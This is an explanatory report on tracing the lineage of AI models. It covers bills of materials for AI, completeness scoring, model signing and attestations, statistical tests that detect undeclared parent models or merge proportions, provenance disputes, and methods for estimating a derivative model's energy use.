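A workable rule might be for developers to record a teacher when they deliberately generated or collected its output, scores or rankings for training. For ready-made datasets, the dataset's card could name the models that generated it, and the student's card would only need to link to the dataset. Either way, the link should be separate from `base_model`, because programs that follow the graph have to distinguish the two kinds of ancestor. A student doesn't contain its teacher's weights, so subtracting task vectors or searching for identical layers won't work on it.

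## What do bills of materials for AI record, and how complete are they?

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can name a model's parents, but official guidance and current tools mostly put that information in places other programs won't read. The G7 guidance puts a model's lineage in a description. One generator copies the parent's name from the model card but stores it as a free-form note. Published tests of another generator don't show whether it records parents.

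### The G7 guidance

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It fills in an outline the group published in 2025, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*. The guidance lists 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (about the AIBOM itself) | 10 | Author, tool, date, dependency relationship |
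| System | 9 | Components, data flow, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Producer, description, hash, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that run the system |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, uptime |

The guidance is voluntary, and its 50 elements supplement the general ones for software. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops. None of the elements covers energy, carbon or water.

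One of the two places where ancestry comes up in the G7 guidance is the dependency relationship, which can record either that one piece of software includes another or that it is "largely derived" from another. CISA proposed this wording in August 2025 but dropped it from its general SBOM rules in July 2026. CISA also helped publish the G7 guidance, so it has now published two definitions of the same field. This is most likely because the G7 experts finished in February, five months before CISA released its final text.

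The guidance doesn't make clear whether this link can join two models. It defines the link as one between software components and mentions only forked and backported software, but elsewhere it calls a model a software component, so an author could reasonably record that B is largely derived from A. Merges are harder to record this way. If D's maker had used nine parts of B to one part of C, it would be debatable whether D was "largely derived" from C.

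The other place is the model description, which covers a model's capabilities, limitations and lineage. Under lineage, the guidance suggests naming the model's predecessor, any model used for distillation, and known derivatives. This goes further than Hugging Face's model cards, which have no label for distillation. But the guidance doesn't set a format for the description, so most authors would presumably write a sentence or two. For D, one author might write "a merge of user-one/model-b and user-two/model-c" and another "combines two specialised models". A program could find the parents only from the first description.

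None of the 13 elements for models links to a parent model, but an element for datasets can record that one dataset is largely derived from another.

The guidance also allows several producers for one model, including the companies that pre-trained it and those that fine-tuned it. CISA's general rules call for exactly one producer per component, partly so that readers know whom to contact about a security problem. Under the G7 guidance, B's entry could name both the laboratory that trained A and the person who fine-tuned it. This hints at B's ancestry but identifies producers rather than models, and a reader might mistakenly report a flaw in the medical fine-tuning to the laboratory.

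### Does an SBOM have to list the weights?

An ordinary SBOM might not mention a model's weights. CISA lets SBOM authors leave out "non-code files", although they may include those that matter for security, such as configuration files. A separate program reads the weights, so an author could class them as non-code.

Suppliers still have good reasons to list a model's weights in an SBOM. CISA counts AI systems among the components of software, and a chatbot can't run without its weights, so they fit CISA's definition of a dependency. Leaving them out could also mislead anyone who searches the SBOM for a faulty component. Suppose a hospital uses software built on model A, and the supplier left the weights out of the SBOM. When the laboratory that developed A announces that it gives dangerous advice about drug doses, the hospital will search the SBOM, find no mention of A and wrongly conclude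 that its software is safe.

Weight files can also carry ordinary malware, because some formats can contain code that runs when somebody loads the model. Erfan and colleagues cite several studies of malicious files on model hubs.

CISA's text seems to permit either choice. The G7 guidance is clearer, since it gives the hash of the weights as an example of what to record for a model. Its definition still calls for the hash of an "executable" file, a term also used in CISA's general rules, but most weights aren't executable. A buyer who wants the weights in an SBOM should probably ask for them explicitly.

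### A record for model D

The G7 guidance does not define a file format. CycloneDX, one such format, has supported models since version 1.5, released in 2023. In March 2026, OWASP, the security foundation behind CycloneDX, published the *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, which explains how to describe models in version 1.7.

A bill of materials for AI lists the model as a component of type `machine-learning-model`. For a model on Hugging Face, the guide recommends an identifier that ends in a commit hash, so that it refers to one exact version of the files. A model card section has fields for details such as the model's architecture, datasets and limitations. If a folder holds several quantized versions of a model, each file can have its own component entry.

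A CycloneDX record for D, the equal merge of B and C, could look like this. The names and hashes are invented, and the model card section is left out for brevity.

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "user-three/model-d",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/user-three/model-d@5d20...",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a91c..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
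        "name": "user-one/model-b",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/user-one/model-b@4e1a...",
        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c20..." }],
        "properties": [
          { "name": "example:merge-weight", "value": "0.5" }
        ]
      },
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "user-two/model-c",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/user-two/model-c@90bd...",
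        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e5f8..." }],
        "properties": [
          { "name": "example:merge-weight", "value": "0.5" }
        ]
      }
    ],
    "notes": "Linear merge in bfloat16, made with mergekit 1.0.0"
  },
  "externalReferences": [
    {
      "type": "configuration",
      "url": "recipe.yml",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "30bf..." }]
    }
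  ]
}
```

This record gives the exact version of each parent, which the `base_model` field on D's model card does not. Anyone who has the parents' files can check them against the hashes and use the recipe file to repeat the merge. In this example, each model is a single file. Large models usually come in several files, each with its own hash, and the author would then list those files as parts of the model.

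People can easily make mistakes when writing such records by hand. In OWASP's example of a model stored on GitHub, a short identifier should be based on the full one, but the two contain different commit hashes.

SPDX 3 has an AI profile, a set of fields for describing models. They include the model's limitations, its safety risk and its hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). Links called `trainedOn` and `testedOn` connect the model to datasets. For D's parents, the author would use the same link as for a software fork:

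```
model-d   descendantOf   model-b
model-d   descendantOf   model-c
```

An SPDX link also has a field where the author can state whether the list is complete. Such a statement would remove the doubt that an empty `base_model` field leaves.

If a model D has two parents, B and C, that both derive from model A, the two formats record A differently. CycloneDX places an ancestor's full entry inside its child's entry, so extending D's record back to A requires writing A's entry twice, once inside B's and once inside C's. A program that adds up footprints must match the two entries by their shared identifier, or it will count A's training twice. In SPDX, B and C can both link to a single entry for A.

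### What the formats can't express

Neither CycloneDX 1.7 nor SPDX 3.0.1 has a standard field for the proportions of a merge. The record above stores them in free-form properties called `example:merge-weight`, but another author might call them `ratio` or `share`, and a program that searched for one name would miss the others. OWASP advises organisations to register a prefix for their own property names, which stops two organisations from using the same name for different things but doesn't give merge proportions a common name.

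The ancestry links also don't record how the new model was made. Hugging Face has four labels for this, while `ancestors` and `descendantOf` apply to every kind of derivative without distinguishing between them. Without the plain-English note, a program could guess that D is a merge because it has two parents, but it couldn't determine whether E is a fine-tune or a quantized copy of D, a difference that matters for energy estimates.

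Distilled models have a similar problem because neither format has a separate link for a teacher model. An adapter is easier to describe because its author can list the base model as both an ancestor and a dependency.

### What a completeness score measures

Few people will write a record like D's by hand. OWASP's AIBOM Generator produces one automatically from a model's Hugging Face page, in CycloneDX format, and scores its completeness out of 100. In July 2026 Erfan and colleagues reported running it on 97,940 of the site's 2.9 million models, each with more than 100 downloads. About 84 percent were text-generation models. The mean score was 54.3.

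The generator calculates the score like this:

```
category score = (fields filled / fields in category) × weight
final score    = sum of the category scores × penalty factor
```

The penalty depends on the number of missing fields that the tool classifies as critical or important. Two or three missing critical fields reduce the score by 10 percent, and four or more reduce it by 20 percent. Five or more missing important fields reduce it by another 5 percent. The table shows the weights applied to the average results.

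| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.85 |
| External links | 10 | 68.0% | 6.80 |
| **Total before penalty** | **100** | | **57.00** |

The actual mean is about 5 percent below 57, which suggests that most records incurred the smaller penalty and no other.

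The perfect result for required fields gives almost no information about the models, because the generator writes all four fields itself. They are the format's name and version, and the record's serial number and version number. A model with an empty card therefore gets the same 20 points as one with excellent documentation. Nearly every record also got exactly 40 percent for metadata, because the generator filled two of the five metadata fields for almost every model and the other three for almost none.

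As a result, even the worst record scored 46.6, which is what the formula gives for a record with the lowest observed result in every category and the 5 percent penalty. An uploader who provides almost no information therefore gets nearly half the available points. The best score was 68.7, so the scores span only about 22 points.

The score also counts a field as filled whatever it contains. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had more than placeholder text.

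The top score went to 269 models, many of them quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It is unclear whether their records name the original models. Erfan and colleagues list the base model among the things users need to know, and they downloaded that information from Hugging Face, but none of the fields they measured is for a base model. The generator may record it elsewhere in the file. If the score depends only on the fields they list, naming a model's parents does not raise it.

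### Information the generator missed

Eleven fields, including intended use, evaluation metrics and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 records, although many uploaders write about these topics in their model cards. In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) counted section titles in the 10,000 most-downloaded model cards on Hugging Face and found 699 cards with a section called "Uses", 1,118 with "Training Data" and 482 with "Metrics".

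Several of the empty fields, such as `autonomyType` and `informationAboutTraining`, come from SPDX's AI profile, while the generator writes CycloneDX files. They may be empty because the generator checks its own output for fields that it never writes. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

ALOHA, another generator, also reads model cards on Hugging Face and writes CycloneDX. D'Avino and colleagues tested it on 312 models chosen at random from the 1,643 with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. The table compares the share of records in which each tool reported similar information.

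| Information | OWASP generator | ALOHA |
|---|---|---|
| Description (without placeholders) | 0.2% | 43% |
| Intended use | 0% | 25% |
| Evaluation metrics | 0% | 13% |
| Datasets | 39% | 28% |
| Licence | 73% | 91% |

The models in ALOHA's sample are more popular and may have better model cards, so the tools may account for only part of the difference. But popularity can't easily explain why the OWASP generator found no intended use in nearly 98,000 models, while ALOHA found an intended use for a quarter of the models in its sample.

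ALOHA filled 2,274 of 3,744 possible fields (12 for each of 312 models), or 61 percent. D'Avino and colleagues looked at the model cards to see why the other 1,470 were empty. For 77.6 percent of them, the information wasn't anywhere on the card. For 21.6 percent, it was there, but in a section that ALOHA didn't connect with the field. Finding it in every such case would have raised the share of filled fields to 69 percent. For the rest, only people who accepted certain conditions could open the card.

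Descriptions were the main exception. ALOHA missed 178, of which 122 were in an unexpected place on the model card. D'Avino and colleagues had already programmed the tool to recognize common alternatives to Hugging Face's standard section titles, such as "Overview" for "Model Description", but many uploaders invent their own.

ALOHA copies `base_model` and `base_model_relation` from the model card, but it puts them in free-form properties, so a program that looks for ancestors in the pedigree won't find them. The test didn't include the base model among its 12 fields, so the results don't show how often ALOHA found one.

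### Evidence outside the model card

Some of the information missing from a model card is in documents that the card links to. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) followed these links for 26 models that can write code. They searched 77 documents, including model cards, technical papers, dataset pages and code repositories, for evidence on 20 ethical matters such as consent, licensing, energy use and workers' pay.

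For each document and subject, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions, from whether the document mentioned the subject at all to whether it gave something an outsider could check. The score was the number of consecutive yeses, from 0 to 5. In a sample of 230 scores, about 76 percent exactly matched those given by human annotators.

The average score was 1.77 with model cards alone. Adding the linked documents raised it to 2.82 and reduced the share of cases with no evidence from 55 to 34 percent. More than three quarters of the gain came from the publisher's own documents linked in the card's machine-readable metadata, and a generator could follow those links automatically.

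The average could not fall, because Xu and colleagues used the best score from any document. The size of the increase is more informative, but it comes from 26 models that are all official releases from established developers. A volunteer's quantized copy seldom has its own technical paper, so following its links would probably raise its score less.

Current tools can leave a field in an AIBOM empty even when the developer has published the information. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the OWASP generator found the link to the model's technical paper but reported energy consumption as missing, although the paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for one version's pre-training.

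Relying on cards can also give the wrong impression of whether documentation is improving. Xu and colleagues counted changes of three points or more between successive releases from the same developers. They found 14 declines and 7 improvements using only the cards, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included the linked documents.

A tool that follows links can credit a model with evidence about a different one. The card for the 15-billion-weight version of StarCoder2 links to a paper that reports emissions for the two smaller versions, with the largest version's figures promised for later. The tool still gave the largest version full marks for emissions. Two Qwen models link to code repositories that Alibaba has since renamed and that now describe Qwen3. Correcting these errors barely changed the overall averages, but someone looking up the footprint of a particular model would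 get the wrong number. Xu and colleagues want AIBOMs to record which model and version each linked document describes.

Information that looks missing from a model's card is sometimes on an ancestor's card, and a record with a correct lineage can lead readers to it. Six of the 26 models were trained to follow instructions and declared some of their datasets, but five of the six listed only the data from the later stages of training. For four of those five, Xu and colleagues found the original training data by following `base_model` links back one to three steps.

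### Format, tool or uploader?

The table shows who would have to act to fill the main gaps in a model's ancestry.

| Missing information | Where the gap arises | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge proportions, kind of derivation, teachers | Format | Standard fields for each |
| Ancestors that the card names but the pedigree omits | Tool | Copy `base_model` into the pedigree |
| Evidence in linked documents | Tool | Follow the links and check which model they describe |
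| Parents that the card doesn't name | Uploader | Name them, or use software that does so automatically |
| Exact version of each parent | Hub and uploader | A version field, filled in when the model is made |

The gap in the tools is the easiest to close. About two thirds of popular text derivatives on Hugging Face have correct records of their parent models, so a small change to ALOHA would let it produce a usable list of ancestors for most such models. It currently lists none for them, even when the uploader has filled in the model card carefully.

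Tools can't do much about the rest. A generator can look up the parent model's latest version on the hub, but the uploader may have started from an earlier one. The program that did the merging or fine-tuning usually has access to the version used when it runs. If it doesn't save the version, a generator that reads the model card months later can't reliably determine which one was used.

New fields in CycloneDX and SPDX would help least in the short term, because people leave many of the existing ones empty.

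A generator that copied the model card more faithfully would also copy the card's mistakes. Xu and colleagues could trace the original data for all but one of the five models that listed only later training data. The exception was IBM's Granite 20B. Its `base_model` field names Granite 20B itself, so a generator that copied the field into the pedigree would list the model as its own ancestor.

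## Can a model's declared parents be checked?

A model's declared parents can be only partly checked. A digital signature can show that a model's files haven't changed since the publisher signed them, but the publisher may still have named the wrong parent. A record made by the system that trained the model is better evidence of what went into it, but it exists only if the developer used a system that makes one. When the developer declares no parent, as with nearly a third of popular text derivatives, comparing weights can often find one. These comparisons show that two models are related more reliably than they show which came first.

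### Has the file changed?

A user who knows a file's correct hash can detect tampering, but an attacker who can replace a model on a hub may also be able to replace the hash next to it. To prevent this, the publisher can digitally sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't sign an altered model in the publisher's name.

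Google (2023) proposed using software's signing tools for AI models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a program for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It handles models of any format and size, and one signature can cover a collection of files. For D, the merge of B and C in the five-model family, the signed list could look like this, with invented hashes:

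```
weights.safetensors   sha256-a91c...
recipe.yml            sha256-30bf...
README.md             sha256-5e07...   (the model card)
signed by             user-three@example.com
```

Publishers can sign models with their own keys or with Sigstore, a public service that ties a signature to an online account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users checking a model must specify which account they expect. Otherwise, an attacker could sign an altered model with their own account and it would pass the check. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the format.

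If the signature covers the model card, nobody can secretly change the `base_model` line. But the signature is still valid if the publisher signs a card that names the wrong parent. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the check as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended, which doesn't make their claims about it true.

A model's signature also doesn't cover its derivatives. When E's maker quantizes D, nearly every stored number changes, so E has a different hash and needs its own signature. E's record can list D's hash, but this identifies D without showing that E came from it. A sceptic could check a simple quantization by repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes, as with a merge that has a full recipe.

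### Did the stated training take place?

An attestation is a signed statement of how an artifact was made, from which inputs and by whom. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe two software standards that could also cover models. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has a format for recording how a developer built a program and advice on protecting the build. With in-toto, users can check that the right people carried out each step in the right order. An attestation for B, the medical fine-tune of A, might contain this:

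```
step        fine-tune
input       model-a         sha256-11fe...
input       medical-texts   sha256-83aa...
output      model-b         sha256-7c20...
signed by   training-platform.example
```

If D's attestation lists the hash `7c20...` as an input, a program can trace D to B and then to A. Like a lockfile, the record is a by-product of the work.

An attestation's value depends on who signs it. If a model's maker produces the attestation on their own machine, they can list any inputs they like. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a platform that does the training itself. A developer uploads a starting model, data and settings, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and produces a signed bill of materials in CycloneDX format.

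Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. This added about 3 percent to the shortest job and less than 0.2 percent to the longest. The tests used small models, and hashing the 55.6 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B would take longer.

Users have to trust the platform's operator, because one key signs every record. An attacker who stole that key could forge records. The ban on custom code is also a serious restriction. The prototype handles only approved classification and regression tasks, so nobody could use it to fine-tune a chatbot.

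The platform also can't verify where the starting model came from. Someone could slightly alter A, upload it as their own work and receive a genuine attestation for a fine-tune of the altered copy. The attestation would be accurate but wouldn't mention A. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave it to future work to link separate records into a full lineage.

Other systems rely on hardware so that users don't have to trust the operator. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change. The chip signs a statement identifying the software running there. *Atlas* combines this hardware with a service that stores records of each step from data preparation to deployment. It is designed to account for dishonest developers, cloud providers and model hubs, but users still have to trust the chips and the service that keeps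 the records.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to large language models in *PAL*M*, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. Their record of a fine-tuning or quantization run includes hashes of the model before and after, which link D to E as a signature can't. They tested fine-tuning on three models with about four to eight billion weights and quantization on one.

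They report an overhead of less than 11 percent for common operations. Running the machine in protected mode adds further overhead, which an earlier study cited by Spoczynski and colleagues put at less than 10 percent for models such as Llama 2.

Some work on large datasets slows down much more. If the data doesn't fit in protected memory, the system has to hash each record as it reads it from disk, in case the machine's owner has changed it. Analysing a large collection of books this way took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74 percent longer. (Chantasantitam and colleagues give the overhead as 42.5 percent because they divide the extra time by the new total.) With all the data in protected memory, the overhead was about four seconds in more than five and a half hours.

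Chantasantitam and colleagues don't try to defend against physical attacks on the hardware or against side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have previously found side-channel flaws in Intel's protected environments. Neither approach helps with models that already exist, and a developer who wants to hide a parent can train elsewhere.

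### How weights reveal a parent

Developers normally start training a new model from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if the training data is the same. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly.

Comparing weights can link a quantized copy to its parent, even though the copy's hash doesn't identify the parent. One measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two models' weights follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. *modelDNA* reports a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a copy quantized to about four bits per weight. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

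*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. Each layer of a language model has thousands of small units, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's behavior. Their order is therefore an accident of the random starting weights, and fine-tuning preserves it.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. Paired units tend to be in the same position in both models if the models are related, and in random order if they are not. The result is a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much agreement in position between unrelated models.

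Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same structure as Llama 7B. It found all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues put the total training since Llama 2 at 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also correctly treated as unrelated two models that were trained on the same data but started from different random weights.

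Under ordinary training conditions, the p-values are exact, so users can choose the rate of false alarms. With a threshold of one in a million, about one in a million unrelated pairs would look related. But the test can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. If models B and C were both derived from A, it would link B to C as well as to A.

Someone could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that compares two sets of signals within each layer. Anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way, so the two sets still agree. Its results aren't exact probabilities, but they behaved much like probabilities on the 141 unrelated pairs. The test still recognised a fine-tune of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced and retrained part of any one of its layers.

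The second test can also compare models of different sizes. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably reused to make Llama 3.2 3B. Matching layers in this way would help with merges that stack layers from several models. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses other patterns in the weights to distinguish degrees of kinship, ranging from independent origins, to membership in the same series, to a shared base model.

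### Comparing answers instead of weights

Some companies let people use a model online without releasing its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare such models by their outputs. They give the suspect model and a possible parent thousands of short random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They then compare the suspect with control models they believe are unrelated to it. If the suspect's tokens match the possible parent's significantly more often than any control's, the test reports that the suspect is derived from that parent.

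The test was run on more than 600 models with up to four billion weights each. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90 percent of derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct. It did better when the tester named a suspected parent in advance, and produced almost no false positives in that case.

In the collection of smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of derivatives found from 56 to 77 percent, but the share of accusations that were correct fell from 95 to 92 percent. With more prompts, the test also detects weaker similarities, which unrelated models can share because they learned from similar data.

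The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 percent of accusations in the same collection were correct. A medical model may resemble another medical model more than it resembles any general chatbot, so the controls should include models built for the same purpose.

The method can miss heavily retrained models, and Nikolić and colleagues didn't test it against people who deliberately disguise a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues found that simpler output comparisons can mislead. Code Llama is derived from Llama 2, but its answers were less like Llama 2's than those of the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately. The weight tests classified both models correctly.

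### Rebuilding a family tree

If model B is related to A, C and D, a search for its parent has to choose between them. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) use upload dates to do this in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (an earlier version was called *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*). In 99.73 percent of more than 400,000 parent-child links recorded on Hugging Face, the parent was uploaded first.

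Their program measures the distance between the weights of models in a family, using about 100 units from each model. It then links each model, in order of upload, to a close relative uploaded earlier. The nearest relative isn't always the parent. If somebody fine-tunes a model ten times with slightly different settings, the results may be closer to one another than to the original.

The program checks whether models with similar weights also have similar upload dates. If they do, they are probably successive snapshots of one training run, and the program links each to the nearest one before it. Otherwise, it treats them as siblings and chooses the oldest of the close relatives as the parent.

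Quantized copies cause a similar problem because they are almost as close to the parent's other derivatives as the parent is. The program assumes that no model is derived from a quantized copy, which holds for 99.41 percent of quantized models on the hub. Without this assumption, its accuracy in one Llama family fell from 80 to 37 percent.

For three model families, the table compares the share of parents found with the results of MoTHer, an earlier method from the same group. MoTHer infers which of two related models is the parent from the number of extreme values in their weights, and it assumes that every model has one parent.

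| Family | MoTHer | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (images) | 51% | 85% |

These results are good enough to suggest a missing parent but not to establish a long ancestry. If each link has an 80 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, a three-link chain is entirely right only about half the time. The correct answers used for scoring also came from the hub's own records, so the parents of undocumented models may be harder to identify.

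The newer method doesn't really solve the problem of identifying a merged model's parents. Popular merging programs usually write the parents' names on the model card, and Horwitz and colleagues use those names where they exist. Deleted models are also a problem, because nobody can compare weights with a missing parent unless someone has kept a copy. Of the 33,870 parent models Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were no longer on the hub.

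### Finding the parents of a merge

Nobody can work out B's weights from D alone, but someone who already has A, B and C can estimate how much of each went into D. *modelDNA* does this by looking at how far B, C and D have moved from A. Two weights are enough to show the principle:

```
              A      B      C      D
weight 1    0.50   0.58   0.46   0.52
weight 2    0.20   0.22   0.30   0.26

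weight 1:   0.02 = 0.08 × share of B − 0.04 × share of C
weight 2:   0.06 = 0.02 × share of B + 0.10 × share of C
```

The only solution is one half for each parent. Real merges don't always fit exactly, so the tool looks for the shares that best fit about half a million sampled weights. For Monarch-7B, a merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labeled the result ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added random noise.

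The tool's answer also depends on which candidate parents the user supplies. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When Monarch-7B was among the candidates, the tool gave it a share of 1.000. When the list omitted Monarch-7B but included earlier ancestors, the tool gave one of them 0.44, which reflects distant ancestry rather than how AlphaMonarch-7B was made. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding every likely source. Its method returns a set of models meant to include all the true sources with a chosen level of confidence.

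*modelDNA* searches for a single parent by comparing a model with 37 well-known base models. It downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model and takes about two minutes. In a test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives with well-documented histories and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models.

The test is too small to rule out errors. With no mistakes in 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3 percent. With 13 successes, the tool could miss about a fifth of parents. If someone compared three million models with one unrelated base each, even one false match per thousand comparisons would produce about 3,000 wrong accusations.

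*modelDNA* also has known limitations. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. At four bits per weight or fewer, it can't reliably distinguish a quantized copy from a light fine-tune, though it can still identify the parent. Like other weight comparisons, it can't detect a distilled model's teacher.

The table compares the four main approaches.

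| Method | What it needs | How it decides direction | What it does with an averaged merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | It doesn't | May show kinship, but not which models were merged |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | The user chooses the possible parents | Names at most one parent |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights and upload dates | Upload dates | Uses the parents on the card |
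| *modelDNA* | A sample of the weights | The user or the database supplies the possible parents | Estimates the shares of suggested parents |

### Disputes over undeclared parents

Tests like these can settle whether two models are related, but outsiders need access to the weights and a method they can repeat. *modelDNA* gives two examples from 2024 in which people had to do the analysis by hand. In June, they showed that the Llama3-V project was largely copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In September, users compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which its developer had promoted as a breakthrough fine-tune, and concluded that the claims didn't hold up.

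The evidence is especially clear for Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral. Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with Miqu and with two unrelated models of the same structure. The unrelated models had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54, while Miqu's was too small for the computer to represent. The test shows only that Miqu and Llama 2 share an origin, so identifying Miqu as the derivative depends on knowledge of the models' history. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and present their result as confirming it.

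A dispute over the origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was left unresolved. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely the weights vary in each layer of both models and found that the patterns across layers had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied that Pangu came from Qwen. The group's analysis then disappeared from its public repository, and according to *modelDNA*, no neutral party was able to rerun it.

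People argued about the 0.927 score for days before they saw it next to results for other models. Unrelated pairs typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and known derivatives scored above 0.9. That makes 0.927 suspicious, but the comparison figures came from the same group as the accusation. The measure also reduces each layer to a few numbers, so a chance resemblance is more likely than in a test that matches thousands of units. A repeatable test of that kind would have given the accusers stronger evidence. Huawei's best evidence would have been a record, signed by someone outside the company, that Pangu's training began from random weights.

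## What do derivative models report about energy and emissions?

Most derivative models report nothing about energy or emissions, although an uploader can work out a rough figure in a few minutes and the main formats have a place for it. The figure usually appears only when software fills it in.

### From GPU-hours to litres

Few people can attach a meter to the computer that trains their model, so they usually estimate its footprint from the training time. Raza and colleagues use three formulas:

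```
energy (kWh)    =  GPU-hours × average watts per GPU × overhead / 1,000
carbon (kg)     =  energy × kg of CO2-equivalent per kWh
water (litres)  =  energy × litres per kWh
```

The overhead covers cooling and other equipment in the data centre. A value of 1.1 means the building uses 10 percent more electricity than the computers alone. CO2-equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The water figure covers water that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return to its local source, at the data centre and at the power stations that supply it.

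Raza and colleagues give the example of a small fine-tuning run of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, lasting four hours on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, rated at 400 watts, in an Amazon data centre. They assume an overhead factor of 1.1, grid emissions of 0.4 kg per kWh, and water use of 1.8 to 4.0 litres per kWh.

```
energy  =  4 × 400 × 1.1 / 1,000    =  1.76 kWh
carbon  =  1.76 × 0.4               =  0.70 kg
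water   =  1.76 × 1.8 (or × 4.0)    =  3.2 to 7.0 litres
```

This is the fine-tune's incremental footprint, which leaves out everything Meta used to train Llama 3.

Emissions depend heavily on the grid. Raza and colleagues give a typical range of 0.1 to 0.6 kg per kWh, so the same four hours of computing could produce from 0.18 to 1.06 kg. When they varied the grid, the overhead and the GPUs' workload together for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, their estimate ranged from 301 to 984 tonnes.

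The energy formula also counts only GPUs. If D's maker merges B and C on a CPU, the formula gives zero, even though the merge used electricity. Raza and colleagues make CPU hours optional in their reports.

### When is a figure "measured"?

Raza and colleagues turn the example into a sample record for a model card. The record lists CodeCarbon, a program that tracks energy use, and labels the 1.76 kWh "measured". But they calculated the figure by multiplying the GPU's rated power by the hours it ran. Rated power is an upper limit, and they put typical use at 60 to 80 percent of it. At that level the fine-tune would use 1.06 to 1.41 kWh, so the record may overstate its energy use by 25 to 67 percent.

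According to CodeCarbon's *Track Carbon Emissions with HuggingFace Transformers*, a real CodeCarbon log would include the duration of the run, the power drawn by the processor and the GPU, and the energy used. The formula, by contrast, leaves out the processor.

*Hugging Carbon* uses a third method, which adds 20 percent to the GPU's power for other computing equipment, then adds a fixed 350 watts for each server and its network connection, and multiplies the total by an overhead factor of 1.2. The table applies each method to the same four hours.

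| Method | Energy |
|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues' formula, at 60 to 80 percent of rated power | 1.06 to 1.41 kWh |
| The same formula, at full rated power | 1.76 kWh |
| *Hugging Carbon*'s method, if eight GPUs share the server | 2.51 kWh |
| *Hugging Carbon*'s method, if the server has only one GPU | 3.98 kWh |

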